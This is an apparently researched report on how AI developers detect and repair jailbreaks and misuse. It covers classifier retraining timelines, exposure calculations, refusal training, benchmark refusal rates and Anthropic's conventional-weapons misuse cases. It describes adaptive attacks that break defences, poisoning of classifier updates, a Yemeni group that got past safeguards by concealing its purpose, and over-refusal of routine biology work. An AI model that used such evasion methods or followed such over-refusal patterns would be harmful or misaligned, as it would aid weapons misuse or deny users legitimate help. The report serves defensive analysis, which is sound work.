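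The researchers conclude that training a model against a fixed collection of attacks doesn't protect it from attackers who adapt. They still consider filters worth having because these stop some unsophisticated attackers.

This is strong evidence against trusting a low attack success rate on old prompts, including Anthropic's 0.53%, but weaker evidence about weapons classifiers in use. The 12 defences didn't include Anthropic's, and many of them protect against a different problem, instructions to the model hidden in documents or websites. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power and tested whether a defence could be broken at all. Anthropic has the more modest aim of making attacks slow and expensive enough that few people complete one.

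The defenders in that study also never got to update their defences after an attack, and rapid response depends on doing so. Whether rapid response is enough depends on how much work the next attack takes compared with the next repair, and a test of a fixed defence can't measure that.

Some researchers have tried including an attacker in the training process. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image recognition, training on attacks gave meaningful robustness only when it kept producing new attacks against the model as it learned. *DARWIN* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by continuously training a classifier against an automated attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The classifier caught 95.0% of unsafe material on average across nine benchmarks, but benchmarks are fixed collections, so this result has the weakness Nasr and colleagues warn about. *GuardrailAgent*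 (2026) describes a system that adds the attacks it missed to its reference material. After 90 adversarial prompts, its average detection score was 0.800, which suggests that it learns quickly but still misses too much to protect against weapons misuse by itself.

Attackers may also target the update process. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a small share of planted submissions can make the retrained classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Ming and colleagues say Sangfor has deliberately kept people confirming each new threat because this makes the process harder to corrupt.

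The best public evidence on how well weapons classifiers stop adaptive attackers is still the red-teaming of Anthropic's successive systems, in which people attacked each new version directly and could adjust to it. But Anthropic redesigned those systems as well as retraining them, so the lower rate of high-risk attacks doesn't show what retraining alone achieves. UK AISI's tests of ChatGPT agent come closer to showing this, because OpenAI fixed the same product between rounds.

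In a cleaner and fairly simple experiment, red-teamers would break a classifier, engineers would retrain it on that attack and change nothing else, and the same red-teamers would try again, recording their hours both times. If the first attack took 20 hours and the second took 40, the update would have slowed the attackers even though it didn't stop them. If the second took 20 minutes, the update would have added very little protection, even if it cut the success rate of last month's prompts by 99%.

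## How quickly must a weakness be repaired?

Attackers can use a weakness until the developer releases a retrained classifier. Retraining takes up only a small part of that time.

### Where the time goes

The delay starts when someone outside the company first has a working jailbreak. It includes noticing the jailbreak, checking that it is real, deciding how urgent it is, preparing training examples, training, testing and release.

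In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said that a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate. Releasing it could take longer, sometimes days. The company could often complete an ordinary adjustment in 1 to 10 days, presumably counted from when it learned of the jailbreak. A new kind of defence, such as the restructuring that followed one of the government testers' universal jailbreaks, would take weeks to months.

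Training and evaluation take less than three hours, or about 11% of a one-day repair and 1% of a ten-day repair. Doubling the speed of training would save at most 20 minutes. Most of the repair time is spent on other work, including decisions that people have to make. When Anthropic revised the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, it rewrote the rules and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments before generating any training data, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. That revision was meant to reduce unnecessary blocking, so it was less urgent than fixing a jailbreak, but writing a new rule after an attack requires similar judgement.

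Anthropic also treats some jailbreaks as more urgent than others. Its response depends on whether the jailbreak is widely known, how good and general the resulting answers are, how much work each possible repair would take, and how the repair would affect legitimate users.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available at most 10% to 20% of the time. The company argued that such jailbreaks were hard to find, and that few people had a reason to look because the classifiers covered only a few subjects. It also expected to notice and repair them quickly, and thought that each repair would make the next jailbreak harder to find.

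Anthropic's report doesn't include a calculation behind the range, but a simple approximation shows what it requires. Suppose a new jailbreak appears every *g* days and each one works for *d* days. Over a long period of *T* days there will be *T*/*g* jailbreaks, which work for a total of (*T*/*g*) × *d* days. If no two of them overlap, dividing by *T* gives the share of time in which attackers have a working jailbreak:

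exposed share = *d* / *g* = days open / days between new jailbreaks

The days open include the time before the company notices. In the following invented example, a new jailbreak appears every 60 days.

| Days to notice | Days to fix | Days open | Exposed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 13% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 7% |
| 12 | 5 | 17 | 28% |
| 12 | 1 | 13 | 22% |

If the company takes 12 days to notice a jailbreak instead of three, its exposure rises from 13% to 28%. Cutting the repair time from five days to one then lowers the exposure only to 22%. Even an instant repair would leave it at 12/60, or 20%, which is the top of Anthropic's range. To reach 10%, the company would have to notice and fix each jailbreak within six days.

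Real jailbreaks arrive at irregular intervals, so some will overlap and the simple formula will overstate the exposure. If they arrive independently and at random, the exposed share is 1 – *e*^(–*d*/*g*). For the case with 17 days open, that gives 25% instead of 28%. The correction is small while jailbreaks are rare, but when they stay open for longer than the usual interval between them, the simple formula gives a share of more than 100%.

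Whether Anthropic's expectation holds depends as much on how often people find new jailbreaks as on how quickly engineers fix them. If the company noticed every jailbreak immediately and took ten days to fix it, the exposure would stay within 20% only if new ones appeared no more than once every 50 days. With one-day repairs, they could appear every five days. In May 2025, Anthropic had little experience of how often people would find new jailbreaks once the classifiers were in service.

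### Long gaps and short ones

The exposed share counts every day equally, but one long gap can be much more useful to an attacker than several short ones. Twelve gaps of three days add up to about 10% of a year, and so does a single gap of 36 days. Anthropic's threat model assumes that a novice needs help over weeks or months. That person could get a lot done in 36 days, but with the shorter gaps they would lose access after every three days.

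Someone who can get a complete plan in one sitting needs the safeguards to fail only briefly, and can wait until they do. In the hypothetical example, a new jailbreak appears every 60 days however quickly the company fixed the last one, so faster repairs would shorten the opportunity but not remove it.

Peng and colleagues expect rapid response in general to work better when each failure does relatively little harm, because the developer can then repair the weakness before serious harm builds up. But a single successful attack with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, so relying on quick repairs is reasonable only if Anthropic is right that an attacker needs the model's help for much longer than a repair takes.

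### Slow to notice, quick to fix

A fast repair can make little difference to how long a model is exposed. When a stolen API key gave a few contractors access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain the problem. According to The Next Web's figures, that was less than 0.5% of the total exposure, so halving the response time would have barely shortened it.

The gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms lasted far longer. It began in May 2025, when Anthropic had just said that if its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful requests, it would consider this similar to having a universal jailbreak available, but worse. It expected such periods to be rare. By that standard, the gap could count as most of a year of exposure, although only to the people on those platforms. thezvi was troubled both by the mistake and by how long such mistakes tend to last.

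Jailbreaks are harder to date than these incidents, because a company can't see when an attacker first gets one to work. It can find jailbreaks sooner by having more people look for them. Anthropic gives approved bounty hunters free access to a separate version of its model, where it can monitor their attempts and train on them. It reported an average of more than 100 active participants a month between May 2025 and February 2026.

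Offline monitoring was also supposed to help measure how often people discover new jailbreaks, one of the two numbers in the exposure formula. Anthropic gave this monitoring a lower priority, so it has had to rely more on what bounty hunters, outside testers and threat-intelligence vendors find. In his review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thezvi notes that UK AISI seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. If so, a skilled attacker might also find a jailbreak that those channels would take a long time to notice.

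### Quick patches and slow retraining

Some companies already run systems meant to shorten the whole process. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by Cisco, a networking and security company. The system protects businesses' AI applications against attacks in general and has no special focus on weapons.

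Every night, Cisco's software collects the past day's research papers, security blog posts and vulnerability reports. It gives each item a priority score from 0 to 5:

priority = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

*T* is the score for the attack technique, *M* for the models it affects, *S* for the credibility of the source, and *E* for how practical it is to carry out the attack and prepare a defence. Items that score above a set threshold go to human analysts, and the software archives the rest.

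The formula gives the source as much weight as the technique. Suppose an attack rates 5 on everything except its source, which rates 1. Its priority is (5 + 2.5 + 1 + 2.5) / 3, or about 3.7. The same attack from a fully credible source would get 5. With a threshold of 4, analysts would see only the report from the credible source. Cisco has to filter reports somehow, and many published attacks are theoretical. For weapons safeguards, however, this weighting could seriously delay repairs, because a working jailbreak may well appear first in an anonymous post.

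The analysts have a language model draft a report on each item they take up, then check the report against the original source. If the attack has recognisable wording, they write a text pattern that blocks it. They test the pattern on a large collection of stored prompts to see what else it would block. The test is quick because the rest of the system hasn't changed, so the software can reuse scores it has already calculated. The analysts then release the pattern to customers in stages.

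Meanwhile, another program applies the new technique to a stock of harmful requests, so engineers have training data without waiting for real attacks. But releasing a retrained model takes several days to weeks. Engineers compare its decisions with the old version's, correct systematic mistakes and run it in shadow mode before gradually moving customers to it. They keep the old version available so they can switch back immediately. Swanda and colleagues justify this caution by pointing to security companies whose faulty updates disrupted critical customer systems.

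The text pattern should therefore shorten the time a model is exposed to people who copy an attack word for word. It should help less against people who change the wording, since patterns lost much of their effect on modified jailbreaks in Peng and colleagues' tests. Swanda and colleagues show how a company can organise fast repairs, but they don't establish how fast the repairs are, because they don't report how long Cisco took to respond to any real attack.

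### What Anthropic reported nine months later

As of February 2026, Anthropic still knew of no public universal jailbreak, but it had repaired privately reported jailbreaks more slowly than it had hoped.

The two results are compatible because the expectation covers only public jailbreaks. A jailbreak known only to a bounty hunter and the company could stay open for months without adding any days to the count. Anthropic may reasonably repair such a jailbreak less urgently, but its disappointment suggests that lower priority doesn't fully explain the delay. A slow repair would matter if an attacker found the same weakness independently.

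The February report doesn't say how long these repairs took. It omits the two time ranges from May 2025 but keeps the four factors that determine the response. Anthropic promised to work on its repair times and return to the subject in its next report, which appeared in August. thezvi writes that the August report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier ones. His review doesn't mention repair times, though the report itself may.

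OpenAI's count of the attacks it patched in ChatGPT agent doesn't show how long each weakness stayed open. To judge repair speed, outsiders would need to know at least when a company received each report and when it released the fix. For public jailbreaks, the date of the first post would also show how long the company took to notice.

### Reviews and the 30-day deadline

Repairing individual jailbreaks isn't enough if the reasons for trusting the whole system have changed. In May 2025, Anthropic listed developments that could prompt a review:

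- changes in the threat model, such as attackers needing less time with the model
- lasting changes in the safeguards, or differences in protection between products
- publicly available universal jailbreaks
- leaked credentials, especially from organisations with exemptions
- dangerous subjects that the classifiers don't cover adequately
- signs that jailbreaks are worth more than the bug bounty pays

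If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its safety argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out its safety policy, had to investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". Anthropic also promised to reassess the argument at least once a year.

The 30-day deadline applied to problems with the overall argument, not to individual jailbreaks. It began when Anthropic learned of the change, so it didn't limit how long Anthropic could take to notice it. Anthropic listed possible corrective actions, such as extra filters, more powerful classifiers and higher bounties, but didn't commit to any of them.

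The corresponding part of the February 2026 report has nearly the same list but omits the 30-day deadline. It describes a more concrete check for differences between products. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and verifies that the classifiers block the same content on all three.

This check should reveal a classifier that has stopped working on one of those services, but it evidently didn't reveal the gap on the feedback platforms, which lasted another two months. According to thezvi, the feedback traffic carried an "internal use" flag that kept the biological classifiers from running. Test prompts without the flag would presumably have been blocked as usual, so they wouldn't have exposed the problem.

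### How fast is fast enough?

The acceptable delay depends on how much harm could occur before the repair. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could account for this in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a set threshold.

A red team first measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer adds time for account bans, which it tests separately. It then estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that long, how likely they would be to succeed, and how much more harm they would cause than if the model didn't exist. While the model is in service, the red team keeps attacking and the developer keeps updating the estimate.

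In the example, the developer can correct a problem within one month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real developer conservatively expects to need. The developer has to compare the threshold with its forecast of the risk a month from now, because today's figure will be out of date by the time a correction takes effect.

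A developer that takes longer to repair weaknesses needs a larger safety margin. Suppose the threshold is 100 units of risk, and the current risk is 70 and rising by 20 a month. A developer that needs one month to make a repair forecasts a risk of 90 and can continue as it is. A developer that needs two months forecasts 110 and has to act now.

A forecast based on a steady rise doesn't account for the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. The safety case therefore also requires an upper limit on the harm that could occur between a sudden failure of the safeguards and the developer's response. The more a model could help an attacker in that time, the less the developer can rely on repairing weaknesses afterwards.

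Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. A weakness left open for a month allows enough time to complete a short attempt, while ten days covers only part of one. Ten days could still be too long if the attacker needs the model for just one difficult step.

The hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks. If that isn't enough, it can restrict access to the model. This can end the exposure before a better classifier is ready, but legitimate users lose access too. A developer willing to do this can tolerate slower retraining, as long as it notices the problem in time.

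The method's weak point is its risk estimate, which relies partly on surveys of experts. If Anthropic is right that nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk, a developer can't know whether its true risk is 70 units or 700, and a precise threshold would be falsely reassuring. But the developer can measure how long its own repairs take, and replace the arbitrary month with the time its slowest recent repair took.

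## How do findings change what the model itself refuses?

Classifiers don't cover every exchange. When a vetted user is exempt from them, or a request concerns guns or ordinary bombs, the model's own refusal may be the main safeguard against a harmful answer.

The model writes its own refusals, unlike a classifier's blocks, using the same learned numbers, called weights, that it uses for its other answers. The weights contain no list of forbidden subjects to edit, so engineers normally have to train the model to respond differently.

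### Rules, examples and rewards

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle risky requests. For each risk category, the company has a written specification of what makes an answer safe or unsafe.

In the first stage of training, engineers add the specification to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model, which also has the specification, discards the unsafe examples. The engineers then remove the specification from the requests and train the new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them when real users ask.

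The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1:

reward = *h* × *s*

An answer can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer alternative. The scores in this table are invented.

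| Answer to a risky question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Full instructions score zero, however helpful they are, and a bare refusal scores very little. Yuan and colleagues want the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping strictly to the policy, but the last row shows that multiplying the scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a minor violation. For weapons questions, the scoring model therefore has to heavily penalise even slightly too much detail.

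### From apparent intent to the content of the answer

OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending mostly on what the user seemed to intend. As a result, its o3 model could refuse one request and fully answer another for the same information, because only the first sounded malicious.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed both its training method and its policy on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or help with troubleshooting. A question about how car thieves work now gets a broad overview of commonly known methods. Explicit intent still counts, so the model should refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

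Yuan and colleagues tested the new approach in two comparisons. The first used two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. The second, between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, was more realistic but less controlled, because the two products differ in many other ways. The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. Another model graded every answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

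GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, the new training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left it about as safe on malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness. However, the model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the category that includes biological risks. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

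They also ran 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless lookalikes. In the controlled comparison, the new method was as safe as the old one and about half a point more helpful. Of the unsafe answers from o3, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. The relative gap across all answers should be wider, because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers.

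Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Limited detail | 90% | 53% |
| Products | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Products | Limited detail (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The human ratings make it less likely that the gains come from a grading model that shares OpenAI's assumptions. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because OpenAI recruited reviewers with a good record on office work, and someone without training in biology could easily overlook the one detail that makes an answer dangerous. The reviewers and the grading model also judged each answer separately, so the results can't show whether several permitted overviews together provide something the policy forbids.

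Some later researchers prefer to keep refusals and make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

### How a finding enters training

If reviewers notice that a model's overviews of car theft have started including working instructions for particular cars, policy experts first check the specification. If it says only "broad overview", they might add that an overview must not explain how to defeat a specific lock.

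Engineers then generate new examples under the revised rule. They also have to give the rule to the models that filter the examples and score the answers, or the second stage of training will keep rewarding the old behaviour. Finally, they test the model on requests for instructions and on harmless lookalikes, such as questions from people who have lost their car keys. If the model now refuses the harmless questions, the trainers add good answers to them and train again.

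OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of test conversations based on real traffic in which earlier models had not responded well. A separate set of jailbreak prompts covers biological, violent and cyber risks. Automated attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models, and half come from an attacker whose output OpenAI kept out of the training data.

In a harder test, an attacker can respond to the model's answers and try repeatedly. The model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. If it had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, independent of the others, it would resist 100 in a row only about 37% of the time.

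OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If the company built this test set in the same way, by choosing prompts that had succeeded against older models, the comparison overstates the improvement.

### Why the model usually changes later

After retraining a model, a developer has to repeat its tests across the whole model and take the new version through the same approval process as any other. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and that such requirements slow the company down.

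Engineers can replace a classifier without retraining the model. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% without waiting for Fable 5.1, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's stricter biology protection therefore comes from safeguards around the model.

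Tests before the launch of Fable 5 showed that its responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse. Anthropic dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai, and left the training fix to future releases. Businesses that connect their own software to the model don't automatically get that prompt, so changing it protects fewer people than retraining would.

Developers are releasing new versions sooner. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1. OpenAI published safety information for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) shows that OpenAI had updated versions of both ready by 7 October, with new jailbreak tests. But retraining a new model does not change older ones that remain available, and the influenza researcher in Anthropic's threat report did all the work with older, weaker models.

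### Changing refusals without retraining

OpenAI has partly avoided the delay by training Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. In 2024, the AI security company Irregular recommended something similar for cyber security in *Navigating Dual-Use*. It argued that developers can do more than allow or refuse a request, and should ask users to verify their identity before helping with expert-level dual-use techniques.

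Developers can also make a model refuse less. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life science organisations that has the same weights as Astra and no further training. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, it refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). When refusals didn't count as correct, it answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, compared with Astra's 63.3%. Much of the difference between a public model and a specialist one can therefore come from what the developer lets each model answer.

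Such adjustments are fast, but they presumably work only within the range of behaviour the model learned in training, so a stricter setting may not help with a kind of dangerous request the model never learned to recognise.

The clearest public case of an outside finding changing a model's own refusals may involve this kind of adjustment. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including a version with the biological classifiers switched off. In one test, SecureBio asks an AI agent to help get past companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request at the same stage of testing, even without classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the new model refused 2.1%.

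In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still apply to the dangerous material. A safeguard that checks the content of an answer therefore has to account for methods that can be harmful even when the example is harmless.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November it received an updated version of the model, which refused every request on the test with the classifiers still off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. With its full safeguards on, the model had refused every request both before and after the update, so the update strengthened a second layer of protection rather than closing a gap the public could have used.

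OpenAI probably didn't retrain the model in that week. SecureBio says the versions it tested shared the same underlying model and differed in their safeguard settings. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing resistance to jailbreaks get worse. This fits SecureBio's account, although the quoted sentence doesn't mention SecureBio. Because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, the perfect score on the second attempt is weak evidence of how the model would handle a different dangerous task.

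### What current models refuse

Published refusal rates often mix the model's behaviour with that of the classifiers around it. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 biology prompts, some that a model should refuse for general users and some that it should answer. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts. It answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline ones on 29 October, and 56.7% a week later. Grok 4.7, from xAI, answered at least 97% of the harmless prompts, but its refusal rate on hazardous ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month.

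SecureBio traced both changes to blocks imposed by the companies' systems, not to the models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed in a similar way, with its refusals of hazardous prompts rising from 46% to 74% and almost all of them now coming from an outside block instead of the model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the change didn't affect how often Gemini answered harmless prompts, so stricter protection doesn't always make a model less useful.

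The companies' own reports on their newest models give less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the results of its standard safety tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Those tests cover the whole usage policy, so readers can learn little about weapons from the overall result. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarises the Google model's refusal scores as improved and notes that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase he does not find reassuring. That result is hard to interpret without knowing where Google set the thresholds.

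Tests of longer tasks suggest that models still have trouble recognising danger when nobody states it openly. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, found that leading models missed many concealed threats while refusing a significant share of routine work. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 later did better, refusing 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completing 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model tested exceeded 50% on both. LatchBio attributes the result mainly to the model itself and says that earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did significantly worse. The model's own refusals seem to have improved, but it still failed to refuse about two in five of the dangerous tasks.

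Nearly all of these figures concern biology or cyber attacks. There is much less public evidence on conventional weapons.

### Has real misuse changed refusal training?

Developers often say that what they learn from misuse informs training. Anthropic says that experts' tests of its policies "directly shape our policies, training, and detection systems", and that it can respond to harmful outputs by updating the models that score answers during training. These statements establish that findings can reach training, but Anthropic's example is a banner that directed users to reliable election information, which involved neither weapons nor retraining.

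OpenAI gives more specific evidence. It says it trains its models on attacks written by automated red-teamers and tests them on difficult conversations from real traffic, but it doesn't trace a change in refusals to a particular person or group that misused a model. Findings can also change the tests without changing the training. For example, Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats.

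No developer appears to have publicly documented a change in refusal training that resulted from a named instance of real weapons misuse. Anthropic says it used every case in its September 2026 threat report to strengthen its safeguards, without specifying which safeguard changed in which case. Developers have ordinary reasons for omitting such details. A detailed account could show attackers what the model used to miss, and a training run combines so many examples that even the developer may struggle to attribute a new refusal to one of them.

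## How do findings change the written rules?

Developers rarely publish changes to a model's refusal training, but they do publish dated usage policies, so anyone can compare versions. The dates can show that a rule changed after a finding, but not that it changed because of the finding.

A developer can change written rules besides its usage policy. Each classifier has rules that set which subjects it blocks, and companies keep most of these rules confidential. Conditions of access determine who may use a model, and who may use it with weaker safeguards. A company can change any of these on its own. After the weapons cases described below, Anthropic added classifiers first and reworded its policy later.

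The best evidence that a finding caused a change is a statement from the developer that names the finding. That is still the company's own account, and a company may like to present its rules as the result of careful investigation. If the developer gives no reason, a close match between the new rule and earlier cases is some evidence that they are connected. Timing alone is very weak evidence, because companies revise their rules for many reasons. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes the revision to user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and the company's enforcement priorities.

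Anthropic considers how likely and widespread a misuse is, and what sort of harm it could do, before deciding on policy and enforcement, so a serious case doesn't automatically lead to a new rule.

### Six conventional-weapons cases

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described a new category of misuse, developing software for conventional weapons. It gave six cases, three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen.

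The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of related missiles. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers. They ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or reviewing it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but some got through, partly because the group hid what the software was for.

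The group test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the members asked Claude to help them find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts and warned its partners, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

In one of the Russian cases, a small team, probably freelancers, wanted to build a swarm of attack drones. They designed the software to select targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. The team claimed state funding, which Anthropic couldn't verify.

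In China, a user whom Anthropic believes to be a defence researcher built about 16 software modules for planning attacks on an opponent's radars and air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user in China drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, while claiming to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector.

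The other two cases didn't involve weapons design. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look for ways around European trade controls on dual-use goods and wrote briefings that openly stated this aim. A defence intelligence writer in China collected public information about foreign microwave weapons and the companies that supply their parts.

The people in the four development cases already had relevant expertise and hardware, according to Anthropic. They differ from the novice in the company's threat model for biological weapons, who needs an AI model to supply missing knowledge. Claude mainly saved these developers labour and time. Its contribution is harder to measure because some of them might have finished the same work later without it.

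Anthropic found all four development cases through its own investigations into suspected weapons work. It hadn't yet announced a classifier dedicated to this kind of misuse.

### What the simulated tests measured

Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) on the same day as the threat report. The paper covers tests by the company's Frontier Red Team, an internal group that studies what dangerous people could do with advanced models. Some tests measured how well models can find people from scraps of information, and others measured how well models can write software for weapons.

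Investigators had already shown that the threat was real by finding offenders, so the red team used the tests to show how quickly models are getting better at such work. It compared four Claude models and Kimi K3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weights model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use or ban users.

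In one test, each model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. The model had 12 attempts and could revise its work after each. The red team repeated this five times at each of nine levels of difficulty, for 540 attempts per model.

| Model | Hits at the easiest level | Hits across all nine levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% |
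| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% |

No model succeeded consistently at the hardest levels. The scores include each model's early failures, so they may understate the quality of its final software. Each figure for the easiest level comes from only five separate projects, and one bad design could spoil all 12 attempts in a project. The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is large enough to be convincing, but the gap between the two Mythos models could easily be chance.

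In another test, models had to work out where a photograph was taken. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km. In earlier research, the best human players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street-level images, had a median error of 151 km. The results aren't directly comparable, because the model and the players saw different kinds of pictures and the players could look around the scene. They still suggest that the model is at least as good as most experts at the task.

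Anthropic acknowledges that the weapons tests ran only in simulation, with much simpler images than a real camera would produce, and that real weapons also require materials and manufacturing. The tests didn't measure uplift. But the models worked without the internet or a human partner, so the company regards the results as a minimum. That seems right for a skilled team like the ones in the threat report, though a novice might not know how to turn a good simulation into a working device.

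The drone test gives less support to the claim of consistent progress. It compared recent models of different sizes and didn't track one series over several years. Mythos 5 also scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview.

The result for Opus 5 is more useful for deciding which models need protection, because it did best on the drone test although Anthropic ranks Opus models below the Mythos class in general ability. The real offenders also used less powerful models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that none of the weapons cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. If Anthropic had put weapons classifiers only on its most powerful class, they would not have covered the best performer in the drone test or the models used in the misuse it had found.

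### Classifiers that will be imperfect

In the threat report, Anthropic announced that it had recently launched new classifiers to detect and block traffic about high-yield explosives and weapons development.

Anthropic gives the reason for the change in the red team's post, where it writes that its safeguards staff added the classifiers "after identifying misuse of Claude in this domain". In context, "after" indicates cause as well as sequence, because the company presents the classifiers as its response to the risk.

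The simulated tests are more loosely connected to the classifiers. Anthropic says the tests complement the investigations and show why such classifiers are necessary, but it doesn't say that the results prompted the classifiers or influenced what they block. The company may have used the tests to justify a decision it had already made.

It is also unclear how much each investigation contributed. In four of the six cases, Anthropic says specifically that it built the findings into its safeguards. In the microwave weapons case, it says it is still improving its safeguards. Its account of its response to the Yemeni group mentions bans and shared intelligence, although the report's general statement about improved safeguards covers all six cases.

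Anthropic admits that the classifiers "will be imperfect" because the underlying engineering skills are dual use. For example, someone who wants a camera drone to follow a cyclist may ask for much the same code as someone who wants a drone to hit a moving target. A classifier can use other clues, such as a mention of explosives, but a malicious user can leave those out. Anthropic argues that releasing imperfect classifiers and improving them is better than leaving the risk unaddressed.

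Some of the six cases would be hard for any classifier to stop. Each of the procurement manager's requests looked ordinary. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team, eight had done only normal freelance work. To connect the ninth to a weapon, someone would have to use what its owner wrote in that account or evidence from outside the conversation.

A better classifier on Claude also can't affect work that has moved elsewhere. The Yemeni group had its own simulator, and the Chinese air-defence project had a separate model running on an internal network. Kimi K3's low score on the drone test suggests that switching to an open-weights model would have meant a significant loss of capability at the time. But Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights at the easiest level of a different drone test, so the size of the loss depends on the task.

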